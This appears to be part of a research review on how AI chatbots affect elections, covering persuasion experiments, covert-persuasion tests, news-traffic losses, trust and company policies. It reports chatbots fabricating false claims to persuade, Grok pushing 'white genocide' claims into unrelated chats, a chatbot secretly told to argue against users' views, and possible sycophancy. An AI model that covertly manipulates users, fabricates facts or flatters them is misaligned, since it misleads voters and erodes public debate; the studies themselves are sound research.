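A chatbot that explains a complicated policy well ought to change some people's minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tried to separate this kind of influence from the harmful kind by comparing chatbots with deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives its opinions, reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then gives its opinions again. The researchers argue that chatbots' influence is more likely to be legitimate if they change opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll does.

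In one study, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. A control group talked to the same chatbots about travel. The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, and about half were about regulating chatbots. Forty-four percent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Average views on each proposal tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, and the travel group showed no such pattern.

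However, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The gap between the parties' supporters narrowed by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the deliberative polls, but was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may be the cause, since a chatbot contradicts people less than a room of fellow citizens does. People can dislike their opponents less without agreeing with them more, so this result is compatible with the friendlier feelings in the Ballotpedia trial.

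Hewitt and colleagues accept that the comparison with deliberative polls has limits. Someone has to choose the briefing material for a deliberative poll, and there could be good reasons for a chatbot to move people in a different direction. The proposals also didn't ask people to choose between candidates, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot's influence on a vote would be equally benign.

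All six models had much the same influence on opinion, even though participants rated them very differently for accuracy and enjoyment. A voter who switches chatbots may therefore notice a different tone, but the influence on their opinions may be about the same.

### Chatbots told to persuade

In December 2025, Nature and Science published large studies of chatbots told to change people's minds. The Nature study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, concerned real elections. More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to AEI, an American think tank. That is about four times the average effect of the political advertisements researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020.

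The effects were larger when the team repeated the experiment around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The Spokesman-Review reports that roughly 1 in 10 participants there went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them, compared with 1 in 25 in the United States. Some of these people had probably been undecided rather than supporting the other candidate. Most Americans already had a firm opinion of Trump, which may be why they were harder to persuade.

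The chatbots mostly used facts. In one conversation about trust, the chatbot told a Trump supporter about a consumer privacy law that Harris had championed in California and about a $1.6 million fine against the Trump Organization. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots that gave facts were more persuasive than those that told good stories, but were also prone to making false statements. The false statements were just as persuasive as the true ones.

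The chatbots were instructed to be truthful, but their inaccuracies were unevenly spread. In the Nature commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the information models have, according to Nature Asia (2025). If a model has better material on one candidate, it may fabricate more when arguing for the other.

#### What makes a chatbot persuasive

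The Science study was much larger and dealt with issues, not candidates. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults, who talked to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political statements. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

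The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5 points and Grok 3 by 9.1, although both were probably larger. The researchers also changed the models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Extra movement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o, compared with reading a 200-word message it had written | 2.9 |
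| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is reassuring to anyone who fears a chatbot that finds the perfect argument for each voter. The other results in the table are less reassuring, because a group that can't afford to train a large model can still make a small one more persuasive by selecting its replies or telling it to use more facts.

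Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that the models had made and found that the training and instructions that made a model more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. One plausible reason is that a chatbot pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, a news report on the Nature and Science studies, also attributes the chatbots' influence to the amount of information they gave, some of it fabricated.

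A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the immediate change in opinion, so an initial shift of about 9 points would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points.

#### Experiments that found less

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) limits how far these results can be generalised. It also found that LLMs could change opinions on controversial American issues, but messages tailored to the reader and messages that worked through interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The tailoring result agrees fairly well with Hackenburg and colleagues' findings, but the interaction result does not, perhaps because detecting a three-point difference takes a very large sample.

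Luettgau and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o either to agree with the user or to argue for one side. Neither instruction changed the results compared with ordinary GPT-4o. This may not contradict the Science study, because the chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side and the main analysis measured whether people became better at telling true statements from false ones. If some participants moved one way and some the other, the shifts could have cancelled out.

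### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Most people noticed at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could do something similar without getting caught.

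The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. They secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

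The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have a fixed opinion on it and because it fits into everyday conversations about work and money. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the people in the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, and by the end 60 percent of the group had seen it mentioned. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

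Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers differ. One open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated a survey question about a $1,500 monthly payment as an imaginary referendum, covert argument changed the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation changed it by 21.

The 1-point estimate has an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on the imaginary referendum could be zero. The 21 points are a solid result for that question, but the researchers counted neutral answers as votes against basic income. A person who moved from neutral to mildly in favour therefore counted as a new vote in favour, as the undecided people did in *Hidden Persuaders*. The researchers also asked the question immediately after the open conversation.

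The rarity of the covert arguments doesn't fully explain their weak effect. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for them heard more than twice as many as those with the fewest, but didn't change their minds any more. The covert arguments were also short. Sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A passing remark in an answer about a household budget is a much weaker argument than a whole conversation about basic income.

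Even so, people in the covert group were more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that made the arguments longer or more frequent would probably persuade more people but also lose more users. Velez and colleagues think outside audits could also detect such a change, because covert persuasion has to appear in the answers.

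The researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions, so the result doesn't rule out stronger forms of covert influence. A company could also train a model to be persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, or steer it towards biased sources. It could slant all the model's political answers slightly instead of pushing one policy, although auditors would then have more answers to check for bias.

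### Do warnings protect people?

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had some participants read a short warning before talking with a chatbot that would argue against their opinion. The warning explained that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate.

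In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinion by about half. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the second. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

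The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The second experiment alone gave only borderline evidence of an effect. Participants in the Nature study knew the chatbot would try to persuade them and still changed their minds, which also suggests that warnings weaken persuasion without stopping it.

Orchinik and Rand tested chatbots that argued for one side. It isn't clear that a warning would help when an ordinary answer leans a little, because the user would have much less to be suspicious of. A warning that appears every time may also lose its effect once people stop reading it, and one that makes people doubt everything would do harm if the chatbot were correcting a false rumour. Orchinik and Rand call for further research on ways to protect people from manipulation without losing the benefits of accurate AI.

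### Why laboratory effects may not carry over

Participants in most of these experiments were paid to discuss politics for several minutes, which few people do by choice. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 percent of users' political requests. Many of these users wanted help dealing with public institutions rather than a debate. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations, whereas Pew's 8 percent is a share of people.

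Experiments also measure attitudes much more often than votes, and an attitude can change a lot without changing a vote. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Trump supporters raised the points they gave Biden, out of 100, from 8.1 to 10.6 on average. The difference is statistically clear, but somebody who gives Biden 10.6 points will still vote for Trump. Only people near the middle are likely to change sides after a shift of that size. Some participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want, especially just after a chatbot has argued for it for ten minutes.

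Participants in experiments usually hear one side and answer questions a minute later, while in a real campaign the chatbot's argument competes with advertisements, news, friends and the other candidate's reply. Potter and colleagues cite earlier research in which campaign messages persuaded fewer people as election day approached, and in which the effects faded with time. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that campaign contact in general elections had minimal effects across 49 field experiments.

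Chatbots could be more influential in real life than in experiments. People return to the same chatbot for months, and it may remember what they care about. Voters who choose to ask a chatbot about politics are also probably more excited than concerned about AI. In *Hidden Persuaders*, participants with that attitude moved 2.6 points towards Biden, while other participants moved 1 point. But Velez and colleagues argue that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged, and that such people are the hardest to persuade. Both could be true, and no experiment has measured whether enthusiasm for AI or political engagement matters more.

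The effect may also depend on the contest. Nearly all the experiments with candidates involved well-known national leaders. A voter who has never heard of either candidate for county commissioner has no existing opinion of them, so one paragraph from a chatbot could decide their vote. The effect was smaller in the United States than in Canada and Poland, which fits this idea, but none of these experiments tested it in a local race.

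### A worked estimate

Chatbots' effects on individual voters could influence an election result. Suppose 1,000,000 people each vote for one of two candidates, 8 percent of them ask a chatbot about the election, as in Pew's October survey, and 2 in 100 of those who ask switch candidates as a result. Then 80,000 people ask and 1,600 switch.

Each person who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them changes by two votes. If everyone switches in the same direction, the margin changes by 3,200 votes, or 0.32 percentage points. In general:

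change in margin = 2 × share of voters who ask × (share of askers who switch to A − share who switch to B)

The 8 percent comes from a survey, but the 2 in 100 is an assumption, set at half the American figure from the Nature study. The chatbot in that study was openly trying to persuade people, so 2 in 100 is probably too high for ordinary answers. The estimate also assumes that the effect lasts until people vote, and that people who don't ask a chatbot are unaffected by those who do.

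| Voters who ask | How they switch | People who switch | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 in 100, all to the same candidate | 1,600 | 0.32 points |
| 40% | 2 in 100, all to the same candidate | 8,000 | 1.6 points |
| 3% | 2 in 100, all to the same candidate | 600 | 0.12 points |
| 8% | 1.2 in 100 to one candidate, 0.8 in 100 to the other | 1,600 | 0.06 points |
| 8% | 1 in 100 to each candidate | 1,600 | 0 |

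The 3 percent in the table is roughly the share of American adults who asked a chatbot for suggestions on how to choose. The 40 percent is a guess about a future in which chatbots are a normal source of election information. If the people swayed were undecided and would otherwise have stayed home, each would change the gap by one vote instead of two, and the first result would fall to 0.16 points.

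The direction in which chatbots push voters matters as much as the number of users. If all the popular chatbots lean the same way, their effects add up. Hewitt and colleagues found that six models influenced opinion in much the same way, which makes this more likely. If chatbots mainly agree with whoever is asking, Democrats and Republicans both become surer of their existing choice, and few votes change. The net effect can also be zero when many votes change. In the last row of the table, 1,600 people voted differently because of a chatbot, some of them perhaps because of a false claim.

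A shift of 0.32 points could decide a very close race. An ordinary poll would not detect it, since even Pew's October survey had a much larger margin of error.

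## How do chatbots affect news organisations, public debate and trust?

Chatbots depend on journalists for much of their information about a current campaign. Suzgun and colleagues measured this by asking chatbots multiple-choice questions about recent BBC stories. The chatbots answered 89 to 97 percent correctly with web search and 51 to 61 percent without it. But a voter who gets the answer from a chatbot may never visit the site that paid for the reporting.

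Publishers' losses are fairly well documented, at least for Google's AI summaries. Researchers know much less about how chatbots' private answers change public debate, and the claim that chatbot errors lower trust in election results is still conjecture.

### Clicks lost to AI summaries

The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults who agreed to install a tracking app. Lieb reports that they made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. Pew ran each search again in April to see whether a summary appeared, and found one for 18 percent of them.

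| What people did next | Page with a summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link inside the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Some of this gap probably comes from differences in what people search for. Google showed a summary for 60 percent of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "when", but for only 8 percent of searches of one or two words. Somebody who types the name of a newspaper wants to visit it and will click, while somebody who asks when the polls close only wants a time and may get it from the results page even without a summary. Google objects that Pew's method is unrepresentative and says it still sends billions of clicks to websites every day, according to Particle.news' *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*.

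*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week randomised experiment that Agarwal and Sen ran with 1,000 users, which avoids the problem of comparing different kinds of search. Summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33 percent, and users were no more satisfied with them, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Pew's raw figures imply a 47 percent fall in clicks, so the real effect is probably a little smaller than Pew's comparison suggests, but still large.

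Being cited in AI search summaries doesn't make up for the lost traffic. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* followed hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles as Google introduced the summaries. Traffic to English-language articles fell by about 15 percent, even though Wikipedia is one of the sites the summaries cite most.

Neither study separated news from other subjects. In Pew's data, only 5 percent of the links in summaries went to news sites, the same share as in ordinary search results.

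### Traffic to news sites

In September 2026, data from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers, showed that visits to publishers from Google Search had fallen by 40 percent in a year, according to *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026). Visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, also fell, while more readers came to sites directly or through privately shared links.

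AI summaries may not explain the whole 40 percent fall. In Pew's data, people clicked on something after 9 percent of searches with a summary and 15 percent of searches without one, which is 40 percent fewer clicks. Only 18 percent of searches had a summary, so even if summaries caused the entire gap, they would have reduced total clicks by about 7 percent. At Pew's rates, the fall would be 20 percent if half of all searches had a summary, and 40 percent only if every search did. Either summaries now discourage more clicks than they did in 2025, or publishers are losing readers for other reasons too, perhaps including the move from search engines to chatbots.

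Publishers report losses on very different scales. The Financial Times told The Guardian in 2025 that its visits from search had fallen by 25 to 30 percent, according to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 percent, according to Abu-Fadel's *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (2026). The 89 percent figure is a worst case, and DMG Media wants the regulator to act.

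Visits to the top American news sites fell 30 percent, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). But November 2024 had a presidential election, and August is a quiet month for news. Comparing November 2024 with November 2026 would be fairer, though midterms attract fewer readers than presidential races.

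The more a publisher relies on search for its audience, the more it loses when search traffic falls. Search engines now supply 12 percent of North American publishers' page views (Southern, 2026, *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*). Southern warns that this share can fall without any drop in visits from search, because other traffic may have grown. If search traffic fell by 40 percent, a publisher that got 20 percent of its page views from search would lose 8 percent of its page views, and one that got half from search would lose 20 percent.

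The effect on income is harder to work out. Fewer visits mean fewer adverts seen and fewer chances to sell a subscription, but a reader who would have glanced at one page brings in much less money than a subscriber. None of these traffic figures come with matching income figures.

#### Readers who use chatbots

Most of this evidence concerns Google. The best source on chatbots themselves is a survey, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which found that one in ten people worldwide now use them for news each week. Asked why, 39 percent cited speed, 36 percent said they used chatbots to summarise complicated stories, and 35 percent used them to compile stories from different outlets. For the last group, one answer may replace visits to several outlets.

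The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* misstates a figure from the same report when it says that only 4 percent of "active users" regularly click through to the original sources. The 4 percent is a share of all respondents, most of whom don't get news from chatbots. If everyone who clicks regularly is also a weekly user, they make up about 40 percent of weekly users.

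A British survey for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body, gives a lower figure. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users said they click on its links. Both surveys may overstate clicking, since people often misjudge their own habits. Pew recorded behaviour and found that people clicked a link inside a summary on 1 percent of visits, but it counted visits rather than people. Someone who opens a link once a month could truthfully say they click but would barely show up in Pew's data.

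### Local races

The loss of readers could matter most for elections that only one or two outlets cover. Suppose a small newspaper publishes the only article about a school board debate. A chatbot can use that article to answer questions about the race, but the newspaper earns money only from people who visit its site. If too few do, it may not send a reporter to the next debate, and the chatbot will then have no reliable source.

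Some evidence supports the first half of this argument. Small publishers lost 60 percent of their referral traffic (visits through links on other sites) in two years, according to Kalau (2026), in *A 2026 study of search behavior*. Kalau argues that a two-person regional outlet usually has no app, subscriber list or famous name to fall back on. The figure is for small publishers in general, though, and Kalau writes about specialist blogs as well as local news.

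The second half is still a guess. None of these figures show that a newspaper dropped an election story because of AI, and American local papers were closing long before chatbots existed.

Some local newspapers also publish articles written with AI. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers which estimated that AI had partly or fully written about 9 percent of new articles, most often at small local papers. The newspapers rarely disclosed this. If such an article is the only coverage of a race, a chatbot that cites it may be repeating another model's mistake, as with the AI-written voter guides.

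### What licensing deals change

AI companies have signed agreements to pay some publishers for their articles. OpenAI has deals with the Financial Times, Axel Springer, News Corp and Le Monde, among others, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Abu-Fadel reports that by October 2026 Google was also running licensing pilots and testing payments, and that publishers' lawsuits against its AI summaries had stalled.

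These deals give publishers some income that doesn't depend on visits, and give the AI company permission to use articles that might otherwise be behind a paywall. But the publishers in these examples are large and international. A deal with News Corp doesn't help an independent weekly paper in rural Georgia, although the weekly's reporting may be a chatbot's only source for questions about the county commission.

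A publisher without a deal can try to keep its articles out of AI answers, and Abu-Fadel reports that tools for opting out now exist. Opting out protects the publisher's work, but it may remove its reporting from the answers voters read and leaves room for weaker sources. Publishers that stay in get little traffic from the answers.

Something similar may already be happening in Britain. ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and the magazine Marie Claire than on the BBC, according to *Revealed*, an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank. IPPR researcher Roa Powell called it "a warning sign" that the country's most trusted news source can disappear entirely from AI answers. IPPR isn't neutral, since it wants AI companies to pay fairly for news and the BBC to lead an AI news service, but others can easily check the finding.

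A licence also doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will credit the publisher correctly. In a 2025 test, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, gave eight AI search tools material from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked them to identify each article and its source. The tools gave wrong answers more than 60 percent of the time. ChatGPT was completely right 28 percent of the time and completely wrong 57 percent. Perplexity, the best performer, was wrong 37 percent of the time.

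The Next Web notes that some of these articles came from publishers with ChatGPT licences and concludes that the deals did not make retrieval accurate. But it gives no separate results for licensed publishers, so ChatGPT might have done worse without the deals. The tested tools are also old now.

### How well chatbots represent the news they use

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest study of this question. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists from those broadcasters judged 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, separation of fact from opinion, added commentary, and context.

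Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers. These included missing sources, sources that didn't support the claim, and claims about sources that nobody could verify. Twenty percent of answers had significant accuracy problems, and 14 percent were missing important context. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three chatbots.

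Chatbots can damage a news organisation's reputation by misrepresenting its content. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as information from Radio France, changed the wording of the quotation, and linked to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper. During an election, a chatbot could similarly present a comedian's line about a candidate as a national broadcaster's finding.

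The study has two weaknesses. The researchers told the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, an instruction voters rarely give, and this may have caused some of the bad citations. The judges were journalists rating answers that drew on their own employers' work, and those employers compete with chatbots for audiences.

The chatbots had improved since a similar, earlier BBC test. In the BBC's part of the work, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but no second international round seems to have followed. In July 2026, the EBU was still citing the 2025 results (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Newer models have since replaced all those in the study, so its figure of 45 percent is probably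 too high for today's chatbots.

Later tests, including the one by Suzgun and colleagues, suggest that chatbots now get many more facts right but still struggle to put them in context. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots gave correct facts but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. For example, a chatbot might accurately report that a candidate disputes an election result but omit that the courts rejected every challenge.

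Chatbots can also credit an outlet with something it never published, as Meta AI did when it treated a false story as a report by the French magazine Le Point. An outlet can correct its own mistakes but not the versions of its work that chatbots give thousands of users in private.

### Private answers and public scrutiny

Chatbots answer voters privately, which makes their errors harder to correct. If a local paper wrongly reports that a candidate voted for a tax rise, the candidate can ask the editor for a correction, which reaches many of the same readers. If a chatbot tells 2,000 voters the same thing, the candidate may never hear about it. Even if one of those voters sends the candidate a screenshot, the candidate has no way to reach the other 1,999.

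Voters have always received some political information in private. The closest comparisons to chatbot conversations are online adverts that campaigns target at particular groups, and conversations among friends.

| Channel | Who else can see the message | How an opponent can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article or broadcast | Anyone | In the same outlet or a rival one, to a similar audience |
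| Targeted advert | The group the advertiser chose, and researchers if the platform publishes its adverts | With another advert, which may reach different people |
| Conversation with a friend | Only those present | Only through somebody who talks to the same people |
| Chatbot answer | Only the user | By testing the chatbot, complaining to the company or publishing better pages |

Targeted adverts are easier to inspect than chatbot answers. A campaign shows the same advert to everyone it targets, so a platform can store a copy. Meta, for example, has kept a searchable library of political adverts since 2018. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and publishing all of its conversations would expose users' private questions.

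Voters know that a campaign advertiser wants their vote, but an ordinary chatbot answer looks like neutral information and usually isn't meant to persuade.

A popular chatbot can repeat one mistake to everyone who asks. In ISD's audit, five of the six models gave the old deadline for correcting a postal ballot signature in Arizona. Conversations with friends are as private as chatbot answers and probably contain at least as many mistakes, but friends make different mistakes, and each one reaches fewer people. However, a company can fix a chatbot's error for all its users at once, which nobody can do for a rumour among friends.

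Outsiders can detect some problems in chatbots' private answers. Auditors and campaigns can ask the same questions, which is how NewsGuard discovered that some services had repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. Users also noticed when Grok began to bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations. These checks work best when a chatbot gives everyone about the same answer, and much less well when the answer depends on what it remembers about a user, because an auditor doesn't have that person's history.

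Chatbot answers are harder to challenge than targeted adverts but easier to check than private conversations. Whether this makes public debate worse is unsettled, because no experiment has compared what happens to a false claim in each of the three channels.

Not everyone sees moving debate away from news organisations as a loss. In June 2026, 55 percent of Americans thought news organisations had too much power and influence in politics, and 69 percent thought the same of social media companies (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*). The published results don't cover AI companies.

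### Do chatbots divide people or give them the same facts?

The Decoder mentions the risk that chatbots' personalised answers reinforce people's existing beliefs and fragment public debate. It also mentions that chatbots could instead make complicated subjects easier to follow and show people a wider range of views.

Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answering the same questions about the same events drew on substantially different sets of websites, which they call information fragmentation. A voter who uses ChatGPT and a neighbour who uses Gemini may therefore read accounts based on different newspapers without knowing it. But the best chatbots reached the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, so different sources often led to the same facts. People have also long chosen different newspapers, but they usually know which paper they are reading.

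Chatbots' answers also vary with the user's politics, but the average shift towards the user's own party was small in the Princeton audit of real ChatGPT accounts. Two voters with different politics are more likely to get answers that differ in emphasis than answers that contradict each other on facts.

The strongest evidence for the second claim comes from tests of well-known falsehoods. The six models ISD tested refuted most election rumours, even when asked leading questions. When NPR and NewsGuard tested foreign propaganda stories, chatbots were less likely than search engines to leave a false story unchallenged. A voter who believes that noncitizens decide elections will probably meet more disagreement from a chatbot than from friends who share that belief.

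Chatbots are much less reliable when a question contains a small mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed details in questions about real events, as a user might misremember them, and accuracy fell from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent. The weakest model accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. Published fact-checks help chatbots reject well-known rumours, but there are none for an individual voter's mistaken memory of a debate. A voter who asks why a candidate voted against a bill the candidate supported could get a plausible but false explanation.

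Better knowledge doesn't necessarily bring people's opinions closer together. Chatbots helped British participants tell true statements from false ones, but in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, chatbots hardly narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

Chatbots probably help people agree on well-documented facts but do little to reduce disagreement about what to do. Both conclusions rest on tests of single answers or short conversations. No one yet knows whether millions of such conversations make a country more or less divided.

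### Trust in chatbots

In the summer of 2024, about two-thirds of US adults had little or no confidence that AI chatbots and search results gave reliable, factual information. The figure comes from a poll of 1,019 people by AP-NORC and the data non-profit USAFacts, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*. Only 8 percent thought chatbots' answers were always or often based on facts, and 12 percent thought so of AI-assisted search engines. About four in ten expected AI to make it harder to find accurate information about that year's election, while 16 percent expected AI to make it easier.

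That is a useful baseline, but few Americans had asked a chatbot about an election at the time, so many respondents were judging tools they had never used for this. More recent Pew surveys asked Americans who ever get news from chatbots. In August 2026, 57 percent of them said they at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate, as Haner reports. The year before, roughly half said so, according to a Pew survey that Suzgun and colleagues cite.

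The 57 percent is a share of the 35 percent of adults who ever get news this way, or about a fifth of all adults. It also measures perceived errors. Some users will have missed errors, and others will have mistaken a true but unwelcome answer for a false one. A rise could mean that chatbots make more mistakes or that users have become better at spotting them.

People who notice errors may keep using chatbots, and many users trust them. The Decoder reports that 44 percent of active users in the *Digital News Report 2026* trust AI-generated news. In BBC research from 2025, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. The questions differ too much from AP-NORC's to show whether trust has grown since 2024, but the results suggest that chatbot users and younger people trust chatbots more than others do.

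### Do chatbot errors damage trust in the news?

Trust in news was already low, and the *Digital News Report 2026* puts it at 37 percent, the lowest since 2015, according to Advanced Television's account of an EBU event. Luis Jiménez of the EBU argued at the event that AI companies place themselves between newsrooms and audiences and hide the bylines and editorial principles through which journalists earn trust. He may be right, but only one in ten people use chatbots for news weekly, too few to explain much of the decline in trust across the whole public.

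People's trust in a news outlet seems to carry over to AI answers that cite it. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people for AOP. More than 90 percent trusted an AI answer if they completely trusted the outlet it cited, compared with about 25 percent if they were neutral about the outlet and about 10 percent if they completely distrusted it. AOP has an interest in this result, because it helps publishers argue for payment. The result is also a correlation, and trusting people may trust both the outlet and the answer. If trust does carry over, a chatbot's wrong answer becomes more believable when it cites a respected newspaper.

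There is weaker evidence that distrust passes in the other direction, from chatbots to news outlets. The EBU and BBC report cites a survey in which 42 percent of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Respondents held both the AI company and the news outlet responsible. But they were predicting their reaction to an imagined mistake. Most would never notice a real one, and some who did would blame only the chatbot. An experiment that shows people a faulty summary and then measures their trust in the outlet would provide much better evidence.

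### Do chatbot errors damage trust in elections?

No study discussed here measured whether wrong answers from chatbots make voters doubt an election result, though some effect is plausible. A voter in Missouri might take a ChatGPT guide to the polling place and find that the Senate race it describes isn't on the ballot. Most people would conclude the guide was wrong, but someone who already suspected fraud might think officials had removed the race. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot could also blame the election office, which would have no record of what the chatbot said.

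The effect could also be positive. Every chatbot the Brennan Center tested disputed conspiracy theories about fraud. People who believe such theories and ask a chatbot may become more confident in the count, or they may decide that the chatbot is part of the conspiracy. The Brennan Center did not test how believers react to the answers.

Either effect on national opinion would be hard to detect for now. About 8 percent of American adults asked a chatbot about the 2026 elections, and most of them got accurate answers to most questions. Politicians' claims of fraud reach a far larger audience.

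## What rules do companies and governments set for election answers?

In 2026, companies mostly wrote their own rules for how chatbots answer election questions, and several changed them mid-campaign. EU law has started to cover some of these services, but American law barely addresses ordinary wrong answers.

### Five ways to handle a question

When a voter asks a chatbot for the registration deadline, the company can have the chatbot refuse, send the voter to an election office, give the date from licensed data, or give a date from web pages and link to them. If the voter asks whom to vote for, the chatbot can also make a recommendation. Most companies combine these options.

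OpenAI's approach has changed a lot since 2024, when ChatGPT sent Americans who asked where or how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by the state officials who oversee elections. OpenAI (2024) counted about 1 million such answers in the month before the presidential election. On election day and the day after, ChatGPT gave another 2 million answers that referred people looking for results to news sources such as the Associated Press.

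In 2026, ChatGPT gave much of this information directly. OpenAI used Democracy Works' data for registration, deadlines and polling places, and the Associated Press's live vote counts for the United States and Brazil. The company also banned political adverts in ChatGPT and the use of its products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate.

OpenAI's rule on recommending candidates is less clear than it was. In 2024, the company said it had worked to ensure that ChatGPT did not recommend candidates "even when asked explicitly". Its 2026 election policy doesn't repeat this. Under that policy, ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control, and should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to push the user in one direction. A recommendation based on the user's stated priorities could arguably comply.

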